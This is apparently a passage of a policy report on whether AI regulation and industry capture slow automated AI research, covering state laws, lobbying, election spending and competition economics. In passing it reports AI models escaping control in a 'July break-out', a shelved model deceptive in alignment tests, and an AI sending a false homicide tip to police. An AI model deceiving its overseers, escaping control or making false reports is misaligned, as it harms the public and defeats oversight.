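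The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models did not yet apply in any of these cases. Each company already had the technology and could keep developing it in the United States while Europeans waited. So these launches are good evidence that regulation can delay products in one market, but not that it slows research.

American rules have also restricted access to finished models. According to CSIS, the federal government used an export control directive in June 2026 to block people who were not US citizens from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Such a directive would directly affect research if it covered a developer's own employees, because frontier developers hire from all over the world.

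Other delays came from the companies. Anthropic restricted the release of its first Mythos model in April 2026 because it was so good at finding software vulnerabilities. In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra a month before its planned release, though no regulator had ordered it to. Saachi Jain, who leads the company's safety work, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

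Legal and voluntary delays are harder to tell apart than they used to be, because since January 2026 a developer that releases a model in breach of its own framework may be breaking California law. The possible $1 million fine is probably too small to have decided the matter for OpenAI, but a court case over a model the company knew to be deceptive would have been embarrassing. A company can keep using a shelved model internally, so neither kind of delay necessarily slows research.

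### Permits for data centres and power

Building rules are the exception, because they affect research even when a company sells nothing. A data centre supplies no chips to researchers or customers until it opens. Suppose a developer's computing power doubles every six months and slow permits delay all its new capacity by three months. It then has about 71% of the computing power it would have had without the delay. If it cuts every use by the same proportion and λ is 0.5, software progress runs at 84% of the speed it would otherwise have had.

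But the developer decides which uses of its chips to cut. If permits stopped all growth in its compute, a company that began with half its chips on capability research could also reassign the 45% that serve customers. This would keep its research compute growing at the previous rate for about five and a half months. Few companies could afford to give up all their revenue, though some could give up much of it for a short time if they thought they were close to a decisive lead.

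Planning law therefore tends to slow the use of AI before it slows research, which is the opposite of what supporters of pacing want. The Institute for Progress objects on similar grounds to a proposed ban on AI data centres, arguing that it would slow research but also prevent people from using the new capacity to solve other problems. It wants Congress to ensure that companies can build data centres and get enough electricity, partly to give the United States a longer lead and more time to manage the risks. Federal policy already favours construction. In July 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centres.

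Permit decisions also affect computing power only after a delay. Epoch AI estimates that a new data centre takes one to two years to build, so refusing a permit in late 2026 would mostly reduce the computing power available in 2028. If an intelligence explosion began in 2027, as some of the AI Futures Project's forecasters expect, developers would spend most of it using chips they already had or had under construction.

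### Who the rules slow down

AI laws have shown little sign so far of slowing frontier developers, although opponents often say such laws slow everyone. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of improvement had roughly doubled since October 2025, and SB 53 was in force for most of that time. The law may have slowed the company slightly, but other factors sped it up far more. One year under a light disclosure law is weak evidence about how a licensing system or a strict duty of care would affect developers.

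Conflicting state laws could raise the cost of compliance. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's auditing laws for this reason, while OpenAI supported the laws. So far, state laws are similar enough that companies can prepare for them together. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that California, New York and Illinois have in effect created a national standard.

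The fixed costs of complying with rules generally burden small firms most, as the difference between 2.5 and 12 days shows. But in California and New York, the revenue threshold exempts small firms from the most expensive duties. A small company that trains a model above 10^26 FLOP still has to publish a basic report and tell New York about critical incidents, though few small companies can afford to train one.

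Laws on how people use AI are a greater danger to smaller businesses. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affected "consequential" decisions such as hiring. The bill defined these decisions so broadly that an employer might have needed an assessment to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the ad. It exempted small businesses, but many ordinary companies would have had to answer technical questions that AI researchers find difficult. Some would have stopped using AI, and the developers would have lost customers without having to change their research.

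Supporters of regulation reply that rules speed adoption by building trust. CSIS suggests that federal legislation modelled on the state laws could increase trust in American technology worldwide. This is plausible, but CSIS does not measure the effect, and nobody can yet compare the sales of similar models with and without such laws. If the claim is right, safety rules could accelerate an intelligence explosion, because customers who trusted the models would spend more on them and developers would use some of the money to buy chips for research.

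The best-supported claim is that current rules barely affect frontier developers. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) nevertheless calls compulsory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Disclosure might also lead to stronger rules later by giving legislators the evidence to write them.

### Research before release

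The California and New York laws require large developers to explain in their frameworks how they manage catastrophic risk from models they use internally, including the risk from models evading oversight. The RAISE Act also requires them to send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of this risk, normally every three months. Neither law limits how much research a model may do or requires developers to report how much it speeds up research.

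The reporting rules also leave out a great deal. Under the RAISE Act, a "critical safety incident" generally involves death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to escape control, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The Institute for Progress concludes that neither the RAISE Act nor California's SB 53 would have required OpenAI to disclose the July break-out. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thought the veto of his stronger bill, SB 1047, was a mistake.

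Europe's rules apply mainly to companies that put a model on the European market. A developer that kept a new model in an American data centre, and used it only to build the next one, could argue that it had not yet put the model on that market. It would have to comply when it sold the successor in Europe, but the research to build that successor would already be finished.

The AI Incident Reporting Act, a federal bill introduced in June 2026, would require a report if an internal model showed, without prompting, that it could "materially accelerate or automate" the development of advanced AI. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would require periodic confidential reports to the Department of Commerce on the risks of internal use. These provisions would give officials more information about the use of AI to develop AI, but would not restrict it.

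### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan think laws built around individual models will keep failing to cover things like this. Reasoning models had already exposed the weakness of thresholds based on training compute. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model released in September 2024, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though it was almost certainly below the threshold in SB 1047.

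Automated research makes the problem worse. If a model above the threshold discovers a more efficient design, and the company uses that design to train a better model with less computing power, the new model may fall outside the law. Legislators could extend the law to any model that a covered model helped to design, but they would have to say how much help counts, and whether the rule also applies to models that the new model helps to design.

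Under entity-based regulation, the law applies to the company as a whole. In Ball and Ramakrishnan's example, a developer that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to this year, would have to report regularly on new capabilities and dangerous tendencies in any model it was training, storing or using. Nobody would need to decide what counts as a new model. The law could also cover matters that have little to do with any one model, such as how the company protects its secret algorithms or vets its staff.

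A threshold based on spending would also close a gap in the state laws. A start-up that raised several billion dollars, sold nothing and used all its chips for AI self-improvement would not count as a large developer in California or New York, because it would have no revenue. But it would exceed a $1 billion spending threshold in its first year.

A company might try to avoid the threshold by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts already deal with such tricks in banking, labour and bankruptcy law, and that so few companies work at the frontier that evasion would be obvious. They have a weaker answer to the possibility that dangerous capabilities will spread to companies well below the threshold. They expect society would then need much better defences, and perhaps controls on powerful models strict enough to threaten personal liberty.

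Entity-based regulation can cover internal research, but whether it slows that research depends on the duties a legislature imposes. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on this, and describe a range from disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants undergo. An intermediate rule might require an independent auditor to take part in risky internal decisions. If the auditor needed two weeks to approve each new model for use in research, the rule would work much like a 14-day waiting period.

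The Institute for Progress offers five criteria for choosing near-term policies on automated research. The policies should target only activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, and should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. They should have few downsides, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research turns out not to be dangerous. They should not put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, or create a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies.

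Disclosure does well by these criteria. A permanent cap on research compute would probably fail the third, because it would burden developers just as heavily even if AI never sped up research much. A licensing agency might fail the fifth. The institute instead proposes that the government's testing centre agree on danger thresholds with industry and outside experts before anyone reaches them. If a developer crossed one, officials would consider how to shift its chips and researchers towards safety work and serving customers. The thresholds would be guidelines, and the institute does not ask the government or the companies to commit to following them.

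## How AI companies influence the rules made for them

Under the Institute for Progress's proposal, officials would set the danger thresholds together with the companies that might cross them. Developers already help make most of the rules that affect them, and officials could hardly write those rules without the developers' knowledge. The philosopher Thomas Metcalf argued in 2025 that AI safety rules are prone to capture. Dickinson, drawing on the economist Mancur Olson, expects capture of technology laws in general. A few large companies each stand to gain or lose a great deal from a rule, while its effects on everyone else are spread too thinly for most people to organise around. This explains why companies try to shape the rules, but not whether they want them strict or lax.

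### Seventeen interviews

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics, think-tank researchers and funders, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. They showed each interviewee a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. The table gives the number of interviews in which experts called each channel important, with examples of how it could shift a rule in either direction.

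| Channel | Interviews | Toward entry barriers | Toward laxity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 | Legislators make the largest companies' practices the legal standard | Legislators come to see any rule as a gift to China |
| Lobbying | 13 | A company asks for a licence that few others could obtain | A company asks for an exemption |
| Funding research | 10 | Academics recommend tests that only large developers can run | Academics avoid topics that embarrass their funders |
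| Supplying expertise | 9 | Officials learn what is feasible from the best-staffed companies | Companies withhold evidence of danger |
| Campaign money | 4 | Donors back candidates who favour licensing | Donors punish candidates who write safety laws |
| Hiring | Experts disagreed | Former officials defend complex rules that they know how to navigate | Officials who want a job in industry go easy on it |
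| Writing standards | Several | Standards require the leaders' own methods | Standards ask only for what companies already do |

Most of the experts worried that industry influence would leave the rules too weak, or prevent any from passing. Only three interviews touched on companies using regulation against competitors, and two of those experts doubted that this was happening. One thought AI companies did not yet have enough of a business to protect. The other said the idea "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". The first reason no longer holds, because the frontier companies' revenue has multiplied every year since the interviews. The second still holds at the frontier, where the cost of chips keeps out far more companies than any existing law does.

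Most interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy, though little such policy existed in early 2024. The sample was small and not random, and the number of experts who named a channel does not measure how much that channel changed any law. The interviews took place before the industry set up its large political committees, so campaign money would probably rank higher today.

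### Deciding what the argument is about

Companies regularly tell policymakers that the United States must avoid regulating general-purpose AI to beat China, or that safety comes at the expense of innovation. Some have asked for rules on particular uses of AI instead of on the models. If legislators agree, they may spend years regulating hiring software and chatbots for children, and the resulting laws will not affect the use of AI to improve AI.

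Companies' own policies can also become models for law. In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of promises about the precautions it would take as its models became more capable. Two years later California built SB 53 around similar frameworks. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that big companies may want the law to copy what they already do, because they then avoid new costs while competitors have to catch up. Such a law would barely constrain the leading companies. It would be harder on newcomers, though California's revenue threshold limits that effect.

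*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Yew and Judge showing that technical claims about AI safety can redirect oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI companies. The debate then shifts from what a company may do to how to measure its models, which the company understands better than anyone else involved. The former staffer compared this to arguing with an army about its own statistics. But technical work on safety can also strengthen oversight. METR could not have detected the acceleration at Anthropic without good measurements of what the models could do.

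### Lobbyists and former officials

The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington more than doubled between 2022 and 2023, and industry had hired 85% of those active in 2023. In Brussels, 77% of the AI meetings that senior European Commission members registered that year were with industry. Trade associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI, and their largest members may have the most influence over their positions. A company can therefore endorse a law in its own name while its trade association opposes it. Wei and colleagues note that many companies that publicly support regulation are much less supportive in private.

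Lobbying over a single number can greatly change what a law covers. An expert on European policy described attempts to raise the compute threshold above which the EU AI Act's stricter duties apply. Raising it tenfold, to the level in the California and New York laws, would exempt most of the models that those duties now cover.

Former officials often know what to ask about and whom to ask. Cédric O, once a senior French official known for criticising the technology industry, co-founded the AI start-up Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from requirements in the AI Act. Because Mistral was competing with much larger American companies, he was asking for both laxer rules and lower barriers to entry. In Washington, a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives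 at Schumer's first forum on AI.

Some of the experts thought this kind of movement was not yet a serious problem. Others expected it to grow once there were AI rules to interpret, because the people who wrote them would be valuable to industry. In November 2026 Fortune reported that OpenAI had hired Dan Driscoll, two months after he resigned as Army Secretary. The appointment fits OpenAI's expansion into defence work better than an attempt to influence safety rules, though a company that the armed forces depend on may find it easier to resist such rules later.

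Companies also pay for technical specialists to work in government. The former congressional staffer thought having these specialists in legislators' offices made the most extreme regulation less likely. Their influence could lead to better-drafted laws or weaker ones, and an outsider would find it hard to tell which.

### Evidence, research and standards

Officials depend on companies for facts about unreleased models, and companies choose which facts to share. One expert pointed out that OpenAI disclosed much less about GPT-4 than about earlier models, while other companies still published such details. Companies have legitimate reasons for secrecy, such as Anthropic's concern that some of METR's evidence would help other developers go faster, but a regulator cannot easily tell these reasons from excuses.

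A company could also overwhelm officials with technical material, which the law professor Wendy Wagner calls information capture. Tran and colleagues looked for signs of this in the comments on 40 proposals and requests for information about AI from ten federal agencies. They discarded very short submissions and mass mailings, which left 2,664 comments, and used a language model to extract the sources each commenter cited.

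In comments of equal length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Businesses were no more likely than other organisations to cite their own work. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses, so companies may be leaving the formal arguments to the associations that represent them.

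These results count against the idea that companies capture AI policy by flooding public consultations with research. They are weaker evidence about influence in general, because the study measured what commenters sent, not what agencies did with it, and its "business" category covers every kind of company, not just AI developers. A developer's most valuable information also usually comes without a citation. For example, its engineers might tell an agency in a meeting that a proposed test would take six months, and the agency may have no way to check.

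Earlier research on public comments in other fields has had mixed results. Some of the studies that Tran and colleagues review found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have more influence on final rules than others. But an analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments in order to reject them, perhaps to protect the rule in court.

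Independent researchers could check what companies say, but many need the companies' money or chips. At a conference on AI ethics, an academic interviewed by Wei and colleagues asked a group of strong critics of corporate influence how many had ever had ties to DeepMind, and a large percentage had. A company can benefit from such ties without changing anyone's opinion, by funding people who already agree with it. Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding for universities and more technical staff in government.

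The same problem affects auditors and the bodies that write technical standards, and it will matter more once the Illinois audits begin in 2028. An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Companies also have more staff and money for standards meetings than civil society groups do, and one expert suspected some companies of deliberately slowing the work. If a law depends on an unfinished standard, companies gain time without having to change the law.

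### Election money in 2026

Political committees concerned with AI spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Most of the money came from two networks of super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The figures below come from *Leading the Future* and *Public First*, two pages of a Citation Needed tracker run by the writer Molly White.

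| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Stated aim | Light regulation, with a national framework that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Largest known backers | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, $25 million together | Anthropic, $20 million to the parent organisation; Anthropic's chief executive and staff, $3.2 million |
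| Spent on races | $37.6 million by early December | $23.3 million by October 22 |
| Largest item | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | $13.2 million for Alex Bores |

Other companies have their own committees. Meta put $45 million into one that fights state AI bills, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026).

Neither network discloses all its donors. Leading the Future said in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), but its political committees' filings account for only $80.8 million by December. Public First's parent organisation said in June that it had raised $80 million, and Anthropic was the only donor it had publicly named. Sledge notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) that Anthropic barred the use of its donation in elections. This condition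 may make little difference, because Anthropic's money can pay for the group's other work and free up other donors' money for campaigns.

Bores, a New York legislator, co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in 2026. He lost the Democratic primary in June, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. After that race the networks became more cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The largest exception was in South Carolina, where Leading the Future's committees spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). She lost to an opponent who had called her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said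 in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Election results may understate the money's influence, though. Leading the Future copied its methods from a cryptocurrency committee that spent heavily against candidates who favoured regulation. A state legislator who has watched the network spend $8 million against the co-author of an AI law may decide not to propose another. The network also spent much of its general-election money on safe seats, where it could hardly change the result but could earn the winner's goodwill.

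Leading the Future's aims clearly point towards looser regulation, since the kind of national framework it wants could remove state limits on research such as those in California's SB 27. Public First's aims are harder to classify. Critics suspect that Anthropic wants rules that would help its own business, and White told Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that the spending "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". But the RAISE Act, whose co-author received more than half of Public First's spending, would do little to keep new competitors out, because it puts the same duties on Anthropic as on OpenAI and exempts small developers from most of them.

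### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's two frontier AI bills had the same author and much the same purpose, so comparing them is the best way to see what companies have gained from their opposition. Lansing (2026) points out in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* that Anthropic publicly opposed SB 1047 but endorsed the "far weaker" SB 53.

The original SB 1047 would have created the Frontier Model Division and let the state sue developers over inadequate precautions before any disaster had happened. Anthropic objected to both provisions in July 2024. In August the legislature dropped the division and narrowed the power to sue, and Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI, Google and Meta remained opposed. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September, objecting that it applied only to the largest models, whether or not anyone used them for something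 risky.

Even the amended SB 1047 was much stricter than SB 53, which relies mainly on the companies' own frameworks. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and, from 2026, to have a yearly independent audit. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, or using such a model for anything except training and evaluation. The ban would have covered using the model for research inside the company. It would have stopped few models, but it would have given California a legal basis for restricting the self-improvement loop.

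The sequence suggests that industry pressure weakened the law, but there are other explanations. Some academics and members of Congress had also opposed SB 1047, and SB 53 drew on the advice of an expert group that Newsom convened after his veto. He might have rejected a strict bill even if the companies had not opposed it.

Anthropic has since asked for stricter federal rules. Lansing cites a Politico report from October 2026 that the company was quietly promoting a bill that would let the government block the release of a model that posed an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people. Few models would qualify, and a ban on release would not affect internal research. But in the documents for its share offering, Anthropic also said it had advocated standards for the use of AI to accelerate AI development, and that such rules could "slow our growth relative to competitors". Companies list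 even unlikely risks in these documents, so the statement doesn't show that Anthropic expects its own proposals to put it at a disadvantage. A rule that slowed every developer equally would also help the leading company stay ahead.

### The White House Accord

The federal government chose a voluntary agreement. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

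1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including any cyber, biological or chemical danger.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

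The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which raises antitrust questions. The accord creates no legal duties, but Trump told reporters it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

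On paper, the accord goes further than California law in one respect, because SB 53 doesn't require an outside auditor. SB 53 would make a company follow the four layers if it wrote them into its published framework, but the accord doesn't oblige any company to write them in. The first layer applies during training, so it covers models before their release. But even full compliance wouldn't limit how fast a company could use those models to build better ones.

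The White House soon wanted something firmer than a moral obligation. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the administration responded that companies must report security incidents and remedy any harm, and that this was "not optional". The administration overruled the companies within weeks, which suggests that they had not captured it completely, though it cited no new law that would let it punish a company for refusing.

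### What would prove capture

Neither agreement nor influence is enough to meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, which also requires that the industry intended and helped to cause a loss to the public. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 shows agreement, while the amendments of August 2024 show influence, because the legislature changed specific provisions soon after the company objected to them. Anyone who calls those amendments capture must also argue that they made the public worse off. Dean Ball would answer that the agency they dropped was a chokepoint that Californians are better off without.

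The evidence for causation is usually the weakest. It could include a company's internal plans, draft text that reappears in the law, testimony from the officials who made the change, or a comparison with a similar state where companies lobbied less. There is no such evidence for the Accord. Trump wanted to win a race with China and disliked new AI rules, so he might have preferred self-regulation whatever the companies said. One of the six companies was also asking for legislation at the time.

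There is very little evidence that regulation has created barriers to entry. The state laws exempt small developers from their most expensive duties, no American law requires a licence to train a frontier model, and the industry's largest election network campaigns for fewer rules. There is stronger evidence that rules have been weakened. SB 1047 failed, SB 53 and the RAISE Act lost their requirements for outside evaluation before becoming law, and the federal government accepted promises from companies instead of imposing duties. Most of the large companies preferred each of these outcomes. If this is capture, it is corrosive capture, the kind that weakens rules, and it leaves developers freer to automate their research. But capture remains unproven, because people with no stake in the industry also supported each decision.

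SB 27 could supply better evidence, because companies will have to argue, partly in public, for specific numbers where the bill leaves blanks. If developers lobbied for a looser cap on research compute and the legislature then granted it, officials would have to justify the change with a reason that did not come from the companies.

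## Whether protected incumbents would move faster or slower

If a legislature loosened a cap on research compute, every developer under the cap would gain, while a rule that kept newcomers out would benefit only the companies already at the frontier. The effect of such a rule on the pace of their research is much less obvious. Economists have argued since the 1940s about whether firms sheltered from competition innovate more or less, and the claim that captured regulation slows technology depends heavily on the answer.

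### Why a monopolist might not bother

Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) gives the classic argument that firms sheltered from competition innovate less. A monopolist already earns a profit from its old technology. When it innovates, the new profit replaces the old one, so it gains only the difference. A firm in a competitive market earns almost no profit before it innovates, so it gains nearly all of the new profit.

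Suppose a product costs 60 to make, and that at any price *p* customers buy 100 − *p* units. A monopolist makes the most profit by charging 80, which sells 20 units for a profit of 400. An invention then cuts the cost to 40, so the monopolist lowers its price to 70, sells 30 units and makes a profit of 900. If many firms had been competing instead, they would all have been selling at 60 and making no profit. A firm that alone had the invention could charge just under 60, take the whole market of 40 units and make a profit of about 800.

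In 1982 the economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery pointed out that a monopolist's incentive changes if a newcomer might get the invention first. The newcomer would undercut the monopolist and reduce its profit to zero, so getting the invention first is worth the full 900 to the monopolist.

| Who might innovate | Profit without the invention | Profit with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monopolist safe from newcomers | 400 | 900 | 500 |
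| One of many competing firms | 0 | 800 | 800 |
| Monopolist that a newcomer could beat to the invention | 0 | 900 | 900 |

A barrier to entry moves a monopolist from the last row of the table to the first, which cuts its incentive to innovate by almost half. This is the best theoretical support for the view that entry-barrier capture would slow AI research.

But Arrow's effect weakens as the invention becomes more valuable. If a new technology would earn 100 times a monopolist's present profit, the monopolist gains 99 times that profit, so losing the old business hardly matters. Frontier developers think they are in this position. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the media scholar Dave Karpf notes that Anthropic was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion as it prepared to go public.

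### Why a monopolist might do more

The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter argued the opposite in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942). Large firms with market power can pay for research out of their profits, hire the best people, and expect to keep the gains long enough to recover the cost. Schumpeter compared the practices that protect such firms to the brakes on a car, which let people drive faster than they otherwise would.

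In Schumpeter's account, though, new products and methods keep destroying established businesses, so even a firm with no direct competitor has to worry about them. He therefore gives more support to the claim that big firms innovate than to the claim that firms innovate when the law keeps everyone else out.

The cost of frontier AI research fits his argument well. When a developer spends billions of dollars a year on research compute, a market of fifty small companies could not do the same research, however keen they were. A company that expected rivals to copy each new model within weeks would also find it harder to persuade investors to pay for the next one.

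### The inverted U

Philippe Aghion, Nick Bloom and three co-authors tried to reconcile the two views in *Competition and Innovation* (2005). They distinguished industries whose firms have similar technology from industries where one firm leads the others. In both, a firm's incentive to innovate depends on the difference between its profit before and after it innovates.

Suppose a leader earns 10, a laggard earns nothing, and two level firms earn 4 each when competition is mild. If competition becomes fierce, the level firms earn only 1 each. A level firm now gains 9 by pulling ahead instead of 6, so it tries harder. A laggard now gains 1 by catching up instead of 4, so it tries less hard. With little competition, the first effect is stronger. With a lot of competition, more industries have a laggard that has stopped trying, and the second effect is stronger. Innovation should therefore be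 highest at some middle level of competition, and a graph of innovation against competition should look like an upside-down U.

"Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship" tested this on 311 British companies in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. It measured innovation by patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often, and competition by how thin profit margins were. As predicted, innovation was highest at intermediate levels of competition. Because innovation also affects profit margins, the paper used policy changes, such as the Thatcher government's privatisations and the European single market, to isolate the effect of competition.

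Later work has made the result look less general. Juan Correa (2012) found a break in the same data around 1982, when the United States created a special court for patent appeals. More competition went with more innovation before the break, but he found no relationship afterward. Aamir Hashmi (2013) used data on American manufacturers and found that innovation fell slightly as competition rose. He suggested that the results differed because British firms had been more evenly matched.

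Aghion and different co-authors (2009) studied barriers to entry more directly, also in Britain. They found that the threat of technologically advanced newcomers spurred innovation in industries close to the world frontier and discouraged it in industries far behind. AI developers are at the frontier almost by definition, so this suggests that protecting them from newcomers would slow them down.

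None of these studies covers an industry whose product does the research. The 2005 model also assumes that the laggard can always copy the leader's previous step, so the leader never gets more than one step ahead and has no reason to innovate. In an intelligence explosion, each step would make the next one quicker, which would give the leader a strong reason to continue.

### Rules that hurt rivals more

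A company can also profit from a rule that makes its own business more expensive. In 1983 the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman called this raising rivals' costs. The standard example is an American case, *United Mine Workers v. Pennington*, in which a small coal company alleged that the miners' union and the large mines had agreed on wages that small mines couldn't afford. Small mines needed more workers for each ton of coal, so higher wages raised their costs more. Suppose the new wage added $1 a ton to a large mine's costs and $3 to a small one's. If the small mines' costs set the market price, the price would rise by about $3, and the large mines would earn $2 more on every ton.

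A company's support for a rule that slows it down doesn't prove that the company is acting for the public. It doesn't prove self-interest either, even if the rule costs small firms more, because many useful safety rules do too.

The two main rules proposed for AI research would affect competitors differently. A cap that lets each developer use the same percentage of its computing power for capability research would still let the company with the most chips do the most research. A waiting period that applies only to models well ahead of existing ones would mainly delay the leader, so it would be a poor way for a leader to hold others back.

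### One large loop or several smaller ones

People who think captured regulation would prevent an intelligence explosion rely on Arrow's effect. With fewer rivals, a developer has less to fear from finishing second and can spend longer on each model. Senior employees of several developers signed a July 2026 statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

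Those who think capture would speed up an explosion rely on an especially strong form of Schumpeter's argument about resources. If regulation drove out some developers, their chips and researchers could end up with the survivors. If five equal developers became three and divided all the computing power equally, each would have 5/3 of its former research compute. Under the growth law described earlier, with λ at 0.5, each company's software would progress about 1.3 times as fast. If one company got all the compute, its software would progress 2.2 times as fast.

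The survivors might also use less of their computing power for research, since they would face less pressure. Research would slow to its old pace if each of the three cut the share it uses for research by 40%, or if a single survivor cut its share by 80%. These percentages don't depend on λ, but they assume that the survivors get all the chips, which is the most favourable case for the view that concentration speeds research up. If some of the chips went to other industries, a smaller cut would be enough.

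It seems unlikely that three companies would cut their research by 40% just because two others had left. Entry barriers keep out newcomers but don't reduce competition among the companies already inside, and that competition probably drives the pace at the frontier. Amodei writes that his company, Anthropic, has more influence on other developers' safety practices when it leads, "but being ahead also accelerates the field."

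Captured regulation, then, would slow the leaders down only if it left a single company in charge or if the leaders agreed to stop racing. In September 2026 the heads of four frontier developers publicly discussed something like such an agreement.

### The September essay

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the first of his two essays on pacing. He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. The second was the July break-out of OpenAI's models. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars.

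He thought slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. By 2026 models could deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could study these problems directly. He argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

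1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like that of employees. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this step at once.
2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei noted that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support.
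3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and SpaceXAI's Elon Musk all responded favourably the same day, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Altman welcomed a "federal framework that sets consistent safety requirements", which would hold every developer to the same standards.

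President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, though two weeks later he signed the voluntary accord with six companies. He asked why the industry's leaders would want rules that, "if strongly implemented, will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy." Amodei answered that he feared what the technology might do. Amodei's critics suspected that the rules would hurt other companies more than his own.

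### Capture, custody and oligopoly

Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is sincere but "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it, and he was not worried enough to postpone the company's share offering. Karpf argues that Amodei has only called for regulation that would give Anthropic an advantage, such as rules making every developer adopt the tests and audits Anthropic already uses.

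Karpf is especially doubtful about the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks put up with supervisors only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic was advertising entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator with the same skills, working in the same office for a fifth of the pay, would eventually apply for one of those jobs. Karpf compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

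Events since then partly support each side. METR's November findings included criticism of Anthropic's own risk report, which would be unlikely if the company had already captured its evaluator. But Anthropic could redact METR's evidence, a power that banks do not have over their supervisors.

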